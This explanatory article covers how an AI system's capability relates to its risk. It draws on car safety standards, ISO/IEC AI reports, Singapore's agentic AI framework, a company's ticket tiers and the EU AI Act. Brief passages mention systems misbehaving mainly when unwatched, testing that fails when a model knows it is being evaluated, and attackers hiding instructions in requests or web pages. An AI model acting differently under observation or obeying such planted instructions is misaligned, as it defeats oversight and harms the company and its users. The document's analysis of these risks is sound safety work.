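# How the capability of an AI system relates to its risk: action space, supervision and autonomy

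## What the terms mean and how they combine into a risk estimate

Researchers, regulators and companies disagree about whether a more capable AI system carries more risk. A better model makes fewer mistakes at a given job, which suggests that risk should fall. But it may also be able to do more damage when something goes wrong, and people tend to give it more work, wider permissions and less scrutiny. The answer matters to anyone who replaces one AI model with a newer one, and to the legislators and standards committees who decide which systems need extra safeguards.

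Writers on the subject disagree partly because they use "capability" and "autonomy" in several senses. An AI agent that handles a company's IT requests can illustrate all the terms. Employees write in because they cannot log in, need access to a folder or have a broken laptop. The agent reads the request, works out what to do and does it with the software tools it has. In one real case, Dayos, an AI automation company in Singapore, replaced its own ticketing system with one that takes in every internal IT request, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

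### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with tools towards a goal. The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), requires only an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals, a definition broad enough that it arguably includes a thermostat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) adds complex tasks, the use of tools and "little to no human oversight". The oversight condition is awkward because the amount of oversight is one of the things in dispute, and an IT agent that needs an engineer's approval for every action is still an agent.

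Capability is what a system can do when it tries, as measured by tests. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines it similarly, saying that a model has a capability if its attempts would usually succeed, barring unfavourable conditions. The IT agent may be capable of repairing a network fault even though the company has never given it access to the network.

Propensity is how often a system behaves in a given way when it has the chance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) summarizes it as what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. A system can easily have a capability without the propensity to use it. The IT agent, for example, may be able to read the chief executive's mail while it repairs the mail server, but never do so.

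Propensities also affect how well a system works. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four of them, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge). Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance. The method extends the statistics used for school exams, which treat more ability as always better. A question about a propensity instead has a suitable range, and a system can have too little or too much of the propensity. For example, an IT agent with too little risk aversion might wipe a laptop to fix a minor fault, while one with too much might ask permission for every password reset.

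*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming" (roughly, the covert pursuit of harmful goals), grants that an AI system's ability to do harm creates a risk even if the system has no propensity to do it. The paper calls this a risk of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This offers some reassurance about the system's own conduct, but less about what people might tell it to do.

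Action space is the range of actions a system can take, set by its tools and its permissions on them. An agent that can only read the queue of requests has a much smaller action space than one with administrator rights on every server, even if the same model runs both. IMDA also calls action space "capabilities". *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which presents a risk framework for AI agents, likewise defines capabilities as the actions an agent can execute on its own with the tools and resources it has, and states that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier. This claim is about permissions, but a reader who has test scores in mind may take it to mean that more intelligent models are more dangerous, which is much harder to accept.

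Supervision means that people or technical monitors watch, approve or stop a system's actions. In the IT department, an engineer might approve each change before the agent makes it, read a sample of closed requests every two weeks, or install a program that blocks all deletions.

How well a person can supervise an AI system depends partly on the information the system provides. Two terms for this appear in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety-related equipment, published in India as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024). Transparency means that appropriate information about a system's internal processes reaches its stakeholders. Explainability is the system's ability to express the important factors behind its result in terms people understand. An engineer can make good use of a one-line reason such as "account locked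 after five failed logins" without knowing how the model works internally.

Severity is how bad the outcome is if the system fails, including whether anyone can undo it. Wrongly deleting a backup is more severe than wrongly resetting a password, because the backup may be lost permanently, while the reset wastes ten minutes of an employee's time.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Bengio and colleagues define it this way, as do engineers in functional safety, the discipline of keeping equipment in a safe state. General risk management defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be positive. The dispute over capable AI is about risk in the first sense. However, functional safety counts only injury, ill health and damage to property or the environment as harm. That is too narrow for office work, where the worst harm from an IT agent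 is more likely to be something like leaked salary records, so the definition of harm has to include such losses too.

At least one regulatory text treats several of these factors separately. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to consider a model's propensities and "affordances" as sources of risk, as well as its capabilities. Propensities include a tendency to make things up, and affordances are roughly what the set-up around the model makes possible.

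### Levels of automation, and two meanings of "autonomy"

In most policy writing, autonomy means how far a system decides its own steps without human involvement. IMDA uses the word this way, and the British standards body BSI (2024), in a vocabulary for the future-flight industry, defines it as a characteristic on a scale of human oversight and control.

ISO/IEC 22989 reserves the word "autonomous" for a much rarer kind of system, one that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. It classes the six lower levels as levels of automation. The table gives the full ISO/IEC 22989 scale as reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469. The right-hand column, which applies each level to the IT agent, is not part of the standard.

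| Level | Meaning in the standard | The IT agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | The operator fully controls the system | An engineer resolves every request by hand |
| Assistance | The system assists an operator | It drafts a reply, which an engineer corrects and sends |
| Partial automation | Some sub-functions run fully automatically while an external agent keeps control of the system | It sorts requests by urgency; an engineer directs the rest |
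| Conditional automation | The system sustains a specific performance while an external agent stands ready to take over | It resets passwords all day with an engineer on call |
| High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without external intervention | It closes all login requests alone; engineers take the others |
| Full automation | The system performs its entire mission without external intervention | It closes every request alone |
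| Autonomy | The system can modify its operating domain or its goals without external intervention, control or oversight | It decides that payroll needs reorganising and starts on it |

On this scale, an agent that closes every request overnight with no staff on duty is fully automated but not autonomous, because someone else set its goal and domain and it cannot change them. ISO calls this condition heteronomy, meaning operation under outside constraint.

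The difference affects which products a rule covers. A ban on "autonomous" IT agents would probably cover few commercial products, if any, in ISO's sense, but it would cover a great many in the policy sense. TR 5469 acknowledges that other authors sometimes write "levels of autonomy" where it writes "level of automation". From here on, "autonomy" has the wider policy sense except where ISO's definition is the subject.

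A level of automation also omits much of what determines risk, so comparing two agents requires the other factors as well. An agent that resets passwords with no human involved ranks high on the scale but can do little harm. An agent that reconfigures the company's main servers can do far more harm, even though it ranks lower because an engineer stands by.

### A simple estimate

A rough formula brings most of the terms together:

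**expected harm = number of tasks × error rate × share of errors not caught × average cost of an error**

The first three terms give the expected number of uncaught errors, and the last gives their severity. Capability most directly affects the error rate. Supervision determines the share of errors that nobody catches. Action space limits how severe an error can be, since an agent cannot delete what it has no permission to delete. Autonomy affects several terms, because an agent that decides more steps alone gets through more tasks and gives people fewer chances to notice a mistake. Propensity has no term of its own, which is a weakness of the estimate.

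All the figures in the following table are invented.

| Case | Tasks per month | Error rate | Errors not caught | Average cost | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 4% | 10% | $500 | $2,000 |
| Better model, same job | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | $500 | $500 |
| Better model, bigger job | 10,000 | 1% | 50% | $5,000 | $250,000 |

The old model makes 40 errors in a month. Engineers catch 36 of them, and the other four cost $500 each. The better model makes ten errors in the same job and one gets through, so the expected harm falls to a quarter.

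After a few good months, the company's managers naturally come to trust the agent more. They give it ten times as many tasks, cut back on review so that half of the errors go uncaught, and extend its permissions from passwords to servers, where a mistake costs $5,000 on average. The model is as good as before, but it now makes 100 errors a month, 50 of them go uncaught, and the expected harm is 125 times what it was with the old model.

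The larger workload explains only some of this. The expected harm per task was $2 with the old model, fell to 50 cents with the better one and rose to $25 in the bigger job. Most of the increase per task comes from the wider permissions, and the rest from reduced review.

A fourfold fall in the error rate offsets at most a fourfold rise in the product of the other three terms. If the managers double the workload and the new tasks double the average harm from a mistake, the safety gain disappears.

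Capability affects every term of the formula, in some cases by changing what people let the system do. A better model has a lower error rate on the old tasks, but people also give it harder tasks, and the error rate may rise again on those.

Some evidence suggests that the other terms change in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers released AI agents at a sharply accelerating pace in 2025 and that the agents' autonomy rose in parallel. Commercial pressure may explain part of this correlation. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has performed reliably. It expects this bias to become a bigger concern as agents become more capable. If so, reviewers can miss a larger share of errors even when nobody has decided to cut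 back on review.

None of these changes is inevitable. A company can install a better model and leave the workload, permissions and review unchanged, in which case the $500 figure applies. A more capable system might also help people catch errors by checking other systems' work or flagging its own uncertainty. The formula counts only harm, so a riskier arrangement may still be worthwhile. Ten thousand completed tasks may be worth more to the company than the $250,000 it can expect to lose.

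### Where the estimate breaks down

The formula treats errors as independent, like typing mistakes. Suppose instead that the old model's errors all come from one faulty instruction, which spoils all 1,000 tasks in 4% of months and goes unnoticed in a tenth of those months. The company then loses $500,000 in 0.4% of months and nothing in the rest. With independent errors, it would lose more than $5,000 in only about three months out of a thousand, and half a million practically never. The expected harm is $2,000 a month in both cases, so a manager who sees only that figure cannot tell them apart.

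Agents are prone to linked errors because each step builds on the one before. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little stock. An IT agent that misidentifies one server can go on to make mistaken repairs to everything connected to it.

The average cost is also hard to estimate, because companies base it on past errors, which rarely include a catastrophe. Suppose each task carries a one-in-ten-million chance of an uncaught action that destroys records worth $100 million. At 1,000 tasks a month, this adds $10,000 to the monthly expected harm, five times the old model's total of $2,000. Yet the company would expect to see such an event only about once in 800 years. Until then, the average cost calculated from its records would remain $500, which is far too low. An average is also of little use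 for a loss that the company could not survive.

The formula fits deliberate misbehaviour worst. Multiplying an error rate by the share of errors not caught makes sense for honest mistakes, which are as likely to happen when an engineer is watching as when nobody is. But a system with a propensity to act against its instructions might do so mainly when nobody is watching. Misbehaviour would then be most frequent where it is least likely to be caught, so multiplying the two averages would understate the harm.

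The same is true of an attacker who hides instructions to the agent in an IT request and chooses the moment and the target. Testing may also fail to reveal the problem beforehand. Casper and colleagues describe behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice, and call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

Even for ordinary mistakes, the error rate in the formula may be inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict risk in real use. A system that makes errors on 1% of a vendor's test may make them on 3% of one company's requests. The estimate is best for comparing two ways of setting up the same routine job, and it becomes less reliable as the stakes grow.

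### Four views

People disagree about how risk changes as AI systems become more capable. Some think risk depends on how a system is used, because the same model is harmless in one job and dangerous in another, so they would focus on the job. Others think capability itself raises risk, because a system that can do more harm will eventually do some, through misuse, accident or its own conduct, whatever its official job. A third group thinks the danger comes from autonomy and would limit how much a system decides alone, however capable it is. A fourth group thinks more capable systems are safer because they make fewer mistakes and follow instructions better.

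## How standards grade risk by severity, action space, supervision and automation

Committees that write safety standards have to tell engineers how much care a system needs, even though researchers haven't settled which of these views is right. Most of their schemes start from how bad a failure would be, then adjust for what the system can act on, how much it does on its own and whether a person can intervene. These schemes make little use of test scores.

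### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

The car industry has the most explicit scheme. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018 edition), covers hazards caused by malfunctioning vehicle electronics. Engineers list the ways a function could fail, such as the steering suddenly pulling the car towards the next lane, and rate each resulting event on three scales.

Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that may well be fatal. Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and reflects how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. E4 covers situations that take up more than 10% of driving time. Controllability runs from C1 to C3 and reflects how easily the driver, or anyone else involved, can avoid the harm after the failure. At least 99% of drivers would avoid it at C1, at least 90% at C2, and fewer than 90% at C3. A higher number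 always means more danger, so C3 is the least controllable class.

The three ratings together give the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. Events below A need only ordinary quality management (QM). The levels follow a pattern in which the three class numbers add up to 10 for D, 9 for C, 8 for B, 7 for A and anything lower for QM. The levels for the most severe injuries, S3, are as follows.

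| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

Suppose the steering fault happens on a motorway, where a collision could easily kill someone (S3) and where the car spends much of its time (E4). If the motor pulls weakly and the driver has both hands on the wheel, nearly every driver can hold the car in its lane, so the event is rated C1 and the steering system needs ASIL B. Now suppose the same fault occurs on the same road, with the same possible injuries, in a car whose only occupant is asleep in the back. Nobody can correct the steering, so the event is rated C3 and the requirement rises to ASIL D.

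The stricter requirement may not fully make up for the missing driver. At C1, at most one driver in a hundred fails to avoid the harm, so removing the driver makes these faults at least a hundred times as likely to cause it. The standard's numerical target for random hardware failures tightens only tenfold between ASIL B and ASIL D, from one failure in ten million hours to one in a hundred million. On that figure alone, the driverless car would still do at least ten times as much harm. This comparison is crude, because ASIL D also brings stricter rules for design, testing and review that can't be expressed as a failure rate. But it shows a limit of the scale, which gives the same rating, C3, to a car whose driver would avert 85% of accidents and a car with no driver.

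For highly automated vehicles, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a different way to rate controllability. The paper keeps the usual human-centred rating where a person drives or constantly supervises (levels 0 to 2 on the scale of the engineering association SAE). Above that, it combines a class for transferability, T, with a penalty for poor predictability, ΔP:

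**C = min(3, T + ΔP)**

Transferability concerns control from inside the vehicle, and predictability concerns control from outside it, which presumably includes whether other road users can tell what the car will do. A car with a transferability class of 1 and a penalty of 1 would get C2. Worse transferability or predictability never improves the result. The formula caps the result at 3, so an empty seat does not lead to a class harsher than the existing C3. Engineers can also use the formula to argue that some driverless cars deserve a better class than C3.

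The rating does not depend on how good the steering software is. Engineers carry out the analysis as though the system's own safety mechanisms were absent, and the resulting ASIL sets how dependable the system must be. Better software may help a manufacturer meet ASIL D, but it cannot lower the rating to B. Capability matters more directly under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers performance limitations. For example, a camera system can work exactly as designed and still miss a cyclist at dusk because it is not good enough at detecting cyclists.

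### ISO/IEC TR 5469: whether engineers can verify the AI

Conventional software suits functional safety because engineers can check it against a written specification. Much of a machine learning system's behaviour comes from its training data, and some safety standards forbid AI altogether. ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, is a technical report that describes how engineers might still use AI, without setting requirements.

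The report sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well engineers can assure it. Class I covers technology that they can develop and review with existing functional safety standards. Class II covers technology for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods, such as additional testing, to fill the gaps. Class III covers technology for which they cannot identify such methods. One product can contain technology from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network are ordinary code and belong in Class I, while the trained network more likely belongs in Class II or III.

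A separate scale, the usage level, describes what the AI does in the equipment. The table below crosses the two scales, in shortened wording.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-relevant system; automated decisions possible | Existing standards | Suitable requirements for the level | No adequate methods known |
| A2 | Part of the safety-relevant system, e.g. for diagnostics; no automated decisions | Existing standards | Suitable requirements for the level | No adequate methods known |
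| B1 | A development tool only; the resulting function can make automated decisions | Existing standards | Suitable requirements for the level | No adequate methods known |
| B2 | A development tool only; the resulting function makes no automated decisions | Existing standards | Suitable requirements for the level | No adequate methods known |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Suitable requirements for the level | No adequate methods known |
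| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The bottom row, level D, covers AI systems that engineers have isolated so well, for example in a sandbox, that they cannot affect the safety function. The class of such a system doesn't matter. A factory could use a neural network that nobody understands to schedule its production, provided the network cannot influence the emergency stop. A level D system may also keep learning while in use, whereas systems at every other level must finish learning during development.

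The other five rows have identical entries, so the table contains fewer distinctions than its layout suggests. The "suitable requirements" differ from level to level, but engineers have to work them out from the rest of the report.

Neither scale measures capability. A simple formula that an engineer wrote by hand can be Class I even if it predicts machine failures rather badly. If the manufacturer replaces it with a neural network that predicts them much better, the system may become Class II or III because nobody can trace how the network makes its predictions. The manufacturer would then have a harder time making the safety case.

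### Automation, transparency and the other risk factors

TR 5469 also reviews six properties of AI systems that affect risk: the level of automation and control, transparency and explainability, the complexity of the environment, resistance to malicious inputs, hardware problems, and the maturity of the technology. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), by André Steimers and Moritz Schneider, who work on occupational safety in Germany, contains nearly the same list. Steimers and Schneider derived theirs by comparing AI with conventional software, and they also include fairness and privacy, which mostly fall outside the narrow definition of harm used in functional safety.

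According to TR 5469, the level of automation affects risk because it determines how much the operator learns about the system's behaviour and what the operator can do about it. A highly automated system can behave unexpectedly in ways that people find difficult to detect and correct.

An obvious remedy is a supervisor, either a person or a technical device, that approves the system's decisions or intervenes in critical situations. Engineers can give a human supervisor a simulation that predicts the result of each possible decision. But TR 5469 warns that a human in the loop sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can even add to it. In its example, an automated car drives slowly because of black ice on the road. The driver cannot see the ice, does not understand why the car is going so slowly, and takes over.

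The driver's power to intervene made the black-ice accident possible. ISO 26262 assigns a lower risk rating when a person can avoid harm after a failure, but in this case nothing had failed until the driver stepped in. Whether an override helps on balance depends on how often the person corrects a mistake and how often they make one.

This balance can shift as a system improves. Suppose a system makes 100 wrong decisions in every 1,000, and a supervisor catches half of them but also wrongly overrides 1% of the 900 good ones. The supervisor prevents 50 errors and causes nine. If a better system makes only ten wrong decisions in 1,000, the same supervisor prevents five errors and causes about ten. The better system would do better alone if all errors were equally harmful, but they rarely are. Preventing one fatal crash may justify many needless interventions.

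The driver would probably have left the car alone if it had displayed the word "ice". TR 5469 therefore treats explainability as some protection against unpredictable behaviour, but it lists several complications:

- An explanation can be clear and coherent and still be inaccurate or incomplete.
- Too much information about a system's internal workings can confuse its users, or conflict with privacy, security and trade secrets.
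- With current techniques, a system that people can easily understand sometimes makes worse decisions.
- Even decision trees, which have a reputation for being easy to read, quickly become too complex to follow in real applications.

Different people also need different explanations. The driver needs to know about the ice, and the vehicle's engineers may need to know which sensor reading revealed it. An accident investigator may need a recording of the inputs to reproduce the decision. TR 5469 therefore recommends that engineers judge an explanation by whether it suits its intended recipient as well as whether it is correct.

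### A technical supervisor

Engineers can replace the human supervisor with a supervision function, which confines the AI to actions or states they have established as safe. In the simplest version, a conventional program calculates an upper and a lower limit for each command, and the AI may choose any value between them. Engineers sometimes call this a safety cage. If the limits are too tight, the AI's output merely reproduces them, and there is little point in having the AI.

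Fixed limits on commands are often unsuitable for machines that move, because a machine's state does not change the moment it receives a command. Consider a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, at a distance *d*, with brakes that can slow it at a rate *a*. It needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. Engineers can define a safety margin:

**h = d − v²/2a**

The car can stop in time as long as the obstacle is farther away than the car's stopping distance. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that distance is 40 metres. At that speed, the AI can drive without intervention until the obstacle is 40 metres away, when a conventional controller must apply the brakes. In practice, the controller would act earlier to allow for delays. TR 5469 refers to a general version of this method, barrier functions, which can guarantee that a system stays within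 its safe region under stated worst-case assumptions.

This approach is attractive because the guarantee holds however good or bad the AI is, as long as the assumptions are correct. On black ice the same brakes might manage only 1 metre per second squared, and the stopping distance would be 200 metres. A supervisor set for 5 metres per second squared would intervene 160 metres too late. Engineers can choose the pessimistic figure, but then the car brakes for obstacles 200 metres away even on a dry road.

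An office agent is harder to confine in this way because no equation separates safe IT repairs from unsafe ones. A company can block specific commands, but the harm from changing a server setting may depend on what other people are doing with that server. TR 5469 says a technical supervisor is sometimes not feasible, for example when decisions are highly complex or the system has learned new behaviour.

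A successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would go further than TR 5469. Part 1 is to contain requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN. ISO/IEC proposed Part 2 as guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

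### Controllability as a property of the system

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification known as TS 8200, uses "controllability" to mean that an outside controller, either a person or another device, can intervene in the system's functioning. In ISO 26262, the word instead covers anything that lets the people involved avoid harm, including a pedestrian jumping aside. A stop button that takes ten seconds to work would give an AI-driven car some controllability under TS 8200 but almost none under ISO 26262.

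TS 8200 sets two conditions. The system must show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. An IT agent that stops immediately when told to but doesn't show what it is doing fails the first condition, because the controller wouldn't know when to stop it. If the agent reports every step but ignores the command to stop, it fails the second.

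TS 8200 assigns AI systems to levels of controllability and covers the practical difficulties of taking control. A handover takes time and other resources, and it may be unclear for a period who is in charge. The specification cautiously counts uncertain states as unsafe. It classes any system that can no longer receive or execute instructions as "out of control", whether the cause is an attack, a lack of resources or a lost connection. Even a harmless agent is therefore out of control if its network link breaks.

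ISO/IEC recommends controllability at every level of automation and calls it a technical prerequisite for human oversight. Controllability alone does not ensure effective oversight, however. The black-ice car met both conditions reasonably well when it handed control to the driver, but the driver misused it.

### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Industrial safety standards assume that engineers can list the main ways a machine might fail. This is much harder for a general-purpose office agent. Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, published on 20 May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, grades agents mainly by what they may do and how freely they decide to do it.

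The framework has two axes, action space and autonomy. IMDA illustrates them with a software engineering agent:

| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Lists files; needs approval to read one; cannot write or use the web | Browses the web and changes files, but with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Reads any file to diagnose problems; cannot write or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, tests it and deploys it independently |

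An agent's action space depends mainly on whether it can reach only a sandbox or also the company's internal systems or outside services, and whether it can change data or just read it. Its autonomy depends mainly on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved. Human involvement ranges from reviewing every action, to approving important steps or only critical ones such as deleting a database, to just observing or auditing the work afterwards.

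For a full assessment, IMDA divides the risk factors into those that affect the impact of a failure and those that affect its likelihood.

| Factors affecting impact | Factors affecting likelihood |
|---|---|
| How much error the domain and use case tolerate | The agent's level of autonomy |
| Access to sensitive data | Complexity of the task |
| Access to external systems | Exposure to external systems |
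| Scope of actions (read or write, few or many) | Whether an outside party provides or operates the agent |
| Reversibility of actions | Complexity of the whole system, e.g. several interacting agents |

External systems appear in both columns. An agent that can send data to outside services may leak the data or overload the services, which increases the impact. Reading web pages increases the likelihood, because the pages may contain hidden instructions from an attacker.

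This division corresponds roughly to the severity and error terms in the estimate of expected harm. If managers reduce an IT agent's autonomy by giving it a fixed procedure, it will probably make fewer mistakes, but a mistake made with administrator rights will do as much harm as before.

IMDA gives no weights or scores for the factors, so companies must judge for themselves whether a simple agent that handles medical records deserves more attention than a complicated one that handles lunch orders. IMDA says the list is incomplete. It leaves out the ability of the underlying model, and its entry for task complexity covers the number of steps and the amount of analysis, but not how well the model handles them. A task therefore gets the same rating whether it is too hard for the model or trivial.

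### How Dayos turned the factors into tiers

Before putting its agent to work, Dayos scored every type of IT ticket on how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
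| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket with the user's confirmation; no engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions, releases to live systems | Nothing |

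In IMDA's case study, the company reports that it fully retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The tiers let it automate most of its tickets while keeping the agent away from the most dangerous tenth. If the company had banned autonomous agents, it would have lost the savings on password resets, and if it had required engineers to approve everything, they would have wasted time on those resets.

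In this scheme, the agent itself decides how urgent and complex each ticket is, so a sorting mistake can also remove the supervision. The categories also overlap. "Access requests" are in Tier 1 and "permission modifications" are in Tier 3, but an employee who writes "I can't open the payroll folder" could mean either. Suppose 100 of the tickets Dayos receives each month belong in Tier 3. If the agent puts 2% of them in Tier 1, two high-severity requests a month go through without an engineer. A more capable model would presumably sort tickets more accurately, so capability affects the risk here even though none of the three questions covers it.

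The other weak point is the word "reversible". If the agent grants access by mistake, an administrator can withdraw it, but by then an employee may have read other people's salaries. Audits take place only every two weeks and cover only a sample, so the mistake may last a long time. Companies that copy the scheme should probably ask how long an error is likely to go unnoticed, as well as whether someone can undo the action.

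Dayos treats the tiers as provisional. It keeps the agent out of Tier 3 because it does not yet consider agentic AI mature enough, and it plans to reconsider specific actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have been proven in practice. Evidence about the technology can therefore change how much autonomy the agent gets, even though a bad release to a live system would be just as severe.

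### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts the strictest of its ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The others have uses that the Act lists, in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Resetting passwords is not a listed use, but a system that used the same model to rank job applicants would normally be high-risk.

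Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses within the listed areas if they pose at least as much risk as those already included. Article 7(2) lists eleven criteria for that decision. Several closely resemble Singapore's factors: the intended purpose, the data involved, how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, and whether someone can easily correct or reverse the outcome. The Commission must also consider how widely people use the system, what harm it has already caused, how serious future harm could be, and how many people that harm could affect.

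The remaining criteria concern the people affected more than the system. They include whether those people can realistically opt out, whether they are in a weaker position than the organisation using the system, and whether existing law protects them or offers redress. An engineer at Dayos who gets a bad answer from the IT agent can complain to a colleague, but a person whose application for benefits fails may have nowhere else to go, even if the software is equally autonomous and makes mistakes equally often.

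The Act is stricter than the Dayos scheme on reversibility. It bars the Commission from treating an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible, even if technical means exist to undo it. This avoids the payroll problem, at least where a leak violates someone's right to privacy.

Capability is not one of the eleven criteria. It could count in a system's favour, because the Commission must weigh the size and likelihood of the benefits, including improvements in product safety. A very accurate diagnostic tool, for example, has a stronger case on benefits than a poor one. Its accuracy does not take it off the list, but is relevant to whether the Commission should add similar uses.

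Once a system is high-risk, Article 14 requires its provider to design it so that people can effectively oversee it. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
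- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 14 names over-reliance on the system as a danger but does not mention the opposite mistake, overruling the system when it is right, which the black-ice driver made. The duty to enable understanding partly covers this mistake, because a driver who knows that the car can detect ice is less likely to overrule it. But a company could follow the list and still give a poorly informed employee the power to override a system that is right.

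A stop button is also of limited use once an agent has acted outside the company. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, notes that no local control can reverse a sent message or a published file. It therefore recommends approval before such actions instead of monitoring during them. Article 14 leaves room for either, and technical standards will have to supply much of the detail. According to *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024), one role of standards under the Act is to reflect or complete the legal definition of human oversight by giving it technical content.

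None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The EU planned to apply most of them from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### Where capability enters

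None of these schemes uses a model's test scores to decide how much care a system needs. The main exception in law is the AI Act's separate set of rules for general-purpose models. Leaving scores out makes sense because a safety engineer wants to know what happens if the system fails, and a high average score does not make a failed brake less dangerous. Permissions and approval steps are also easier to check than intelligence. An auditor can look up whether an agent has write access to a server, but may need months to establish how well it can repair one.

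Capability mostly matters after the risk has been graded, when someone has to show that the system meets the requirement. A car maker needs dependable software to reach ASIL D, and Dayos needs an agent that can sort tickets. A better model makes both easier but doesn't change how severe a failure would be.

This division works well for a system with a narrow function, because the function largely determines what the system can do. It works less well for general agents. IMDA notes that a "computer use" agent, which operates a screen and keyboard as a person would, can in principle take any action a person could take with a computer and browser. In practice, what the agent can achieve depends on its model. A weak model may fail to navigate a settings menu, while a strong one with the same permissions could reconfigure the company's network. Both agents would have the same action space on IMDA's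 chart, so a company that upgrades from the weak model to the strong one could reasonably conclude that it doesn't need to repeat its risk assessment.

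## The view that risk depends on the use and not on the capability

Standards committees grade AI systems mainly by their use, and some researchers argue that most of the danger also comes from the use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet. They do not use "normal" to mean harmless, and they add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it does not mean mundane or predictable either.

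### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Power in this sense depends heavily on the action space, which people choose. A model that could design a city's water network has little power if its answers only reach a student's screen, while a twenty-line script that runs the city's pumps has a lot of power despite its limited capability.

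The essay describes the feared route to disaster in two steps: rising capability gives AI systems more power, and people then lose control of them. Many who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step and concentrate on alignment, which means making a system act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep rising indefinitely but would intervene at the first step by limiting the power systems receive.

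Narayanan and Kapoor distrust alignment as the main defence against misuse because a model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful. In their example, a model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or phishing, since only the attacker's own software connects the email to a list of victims and stolen passwords. The model could judge better if it saw more of the user's private data, but that would break the security principle of "least privilege", which gives each program or person only the access needed for the task. They would rather rely on email filters, browser protections and staff training, which already work against human attackers.

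They give the main responsibility for accidents to the companies that develop and deploy AI. They expect organisations to give a system more power gradually, after it has proved reliable in less important work. If a robot stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch some "as quickly as possible", the company would stop using it long before putting it in charge of a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best commercial evidence comes from self-driving cars. Cruise fell behind Waymo after losing its licence, and Uber had to sell a self-driving unit known for a lax safety culture. But these are only a few companies, in an industry where people can easily trace a crash to the product. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the market worked much less well for social media, where harm is hard to attribute. They also exclude military AI from their analysis.

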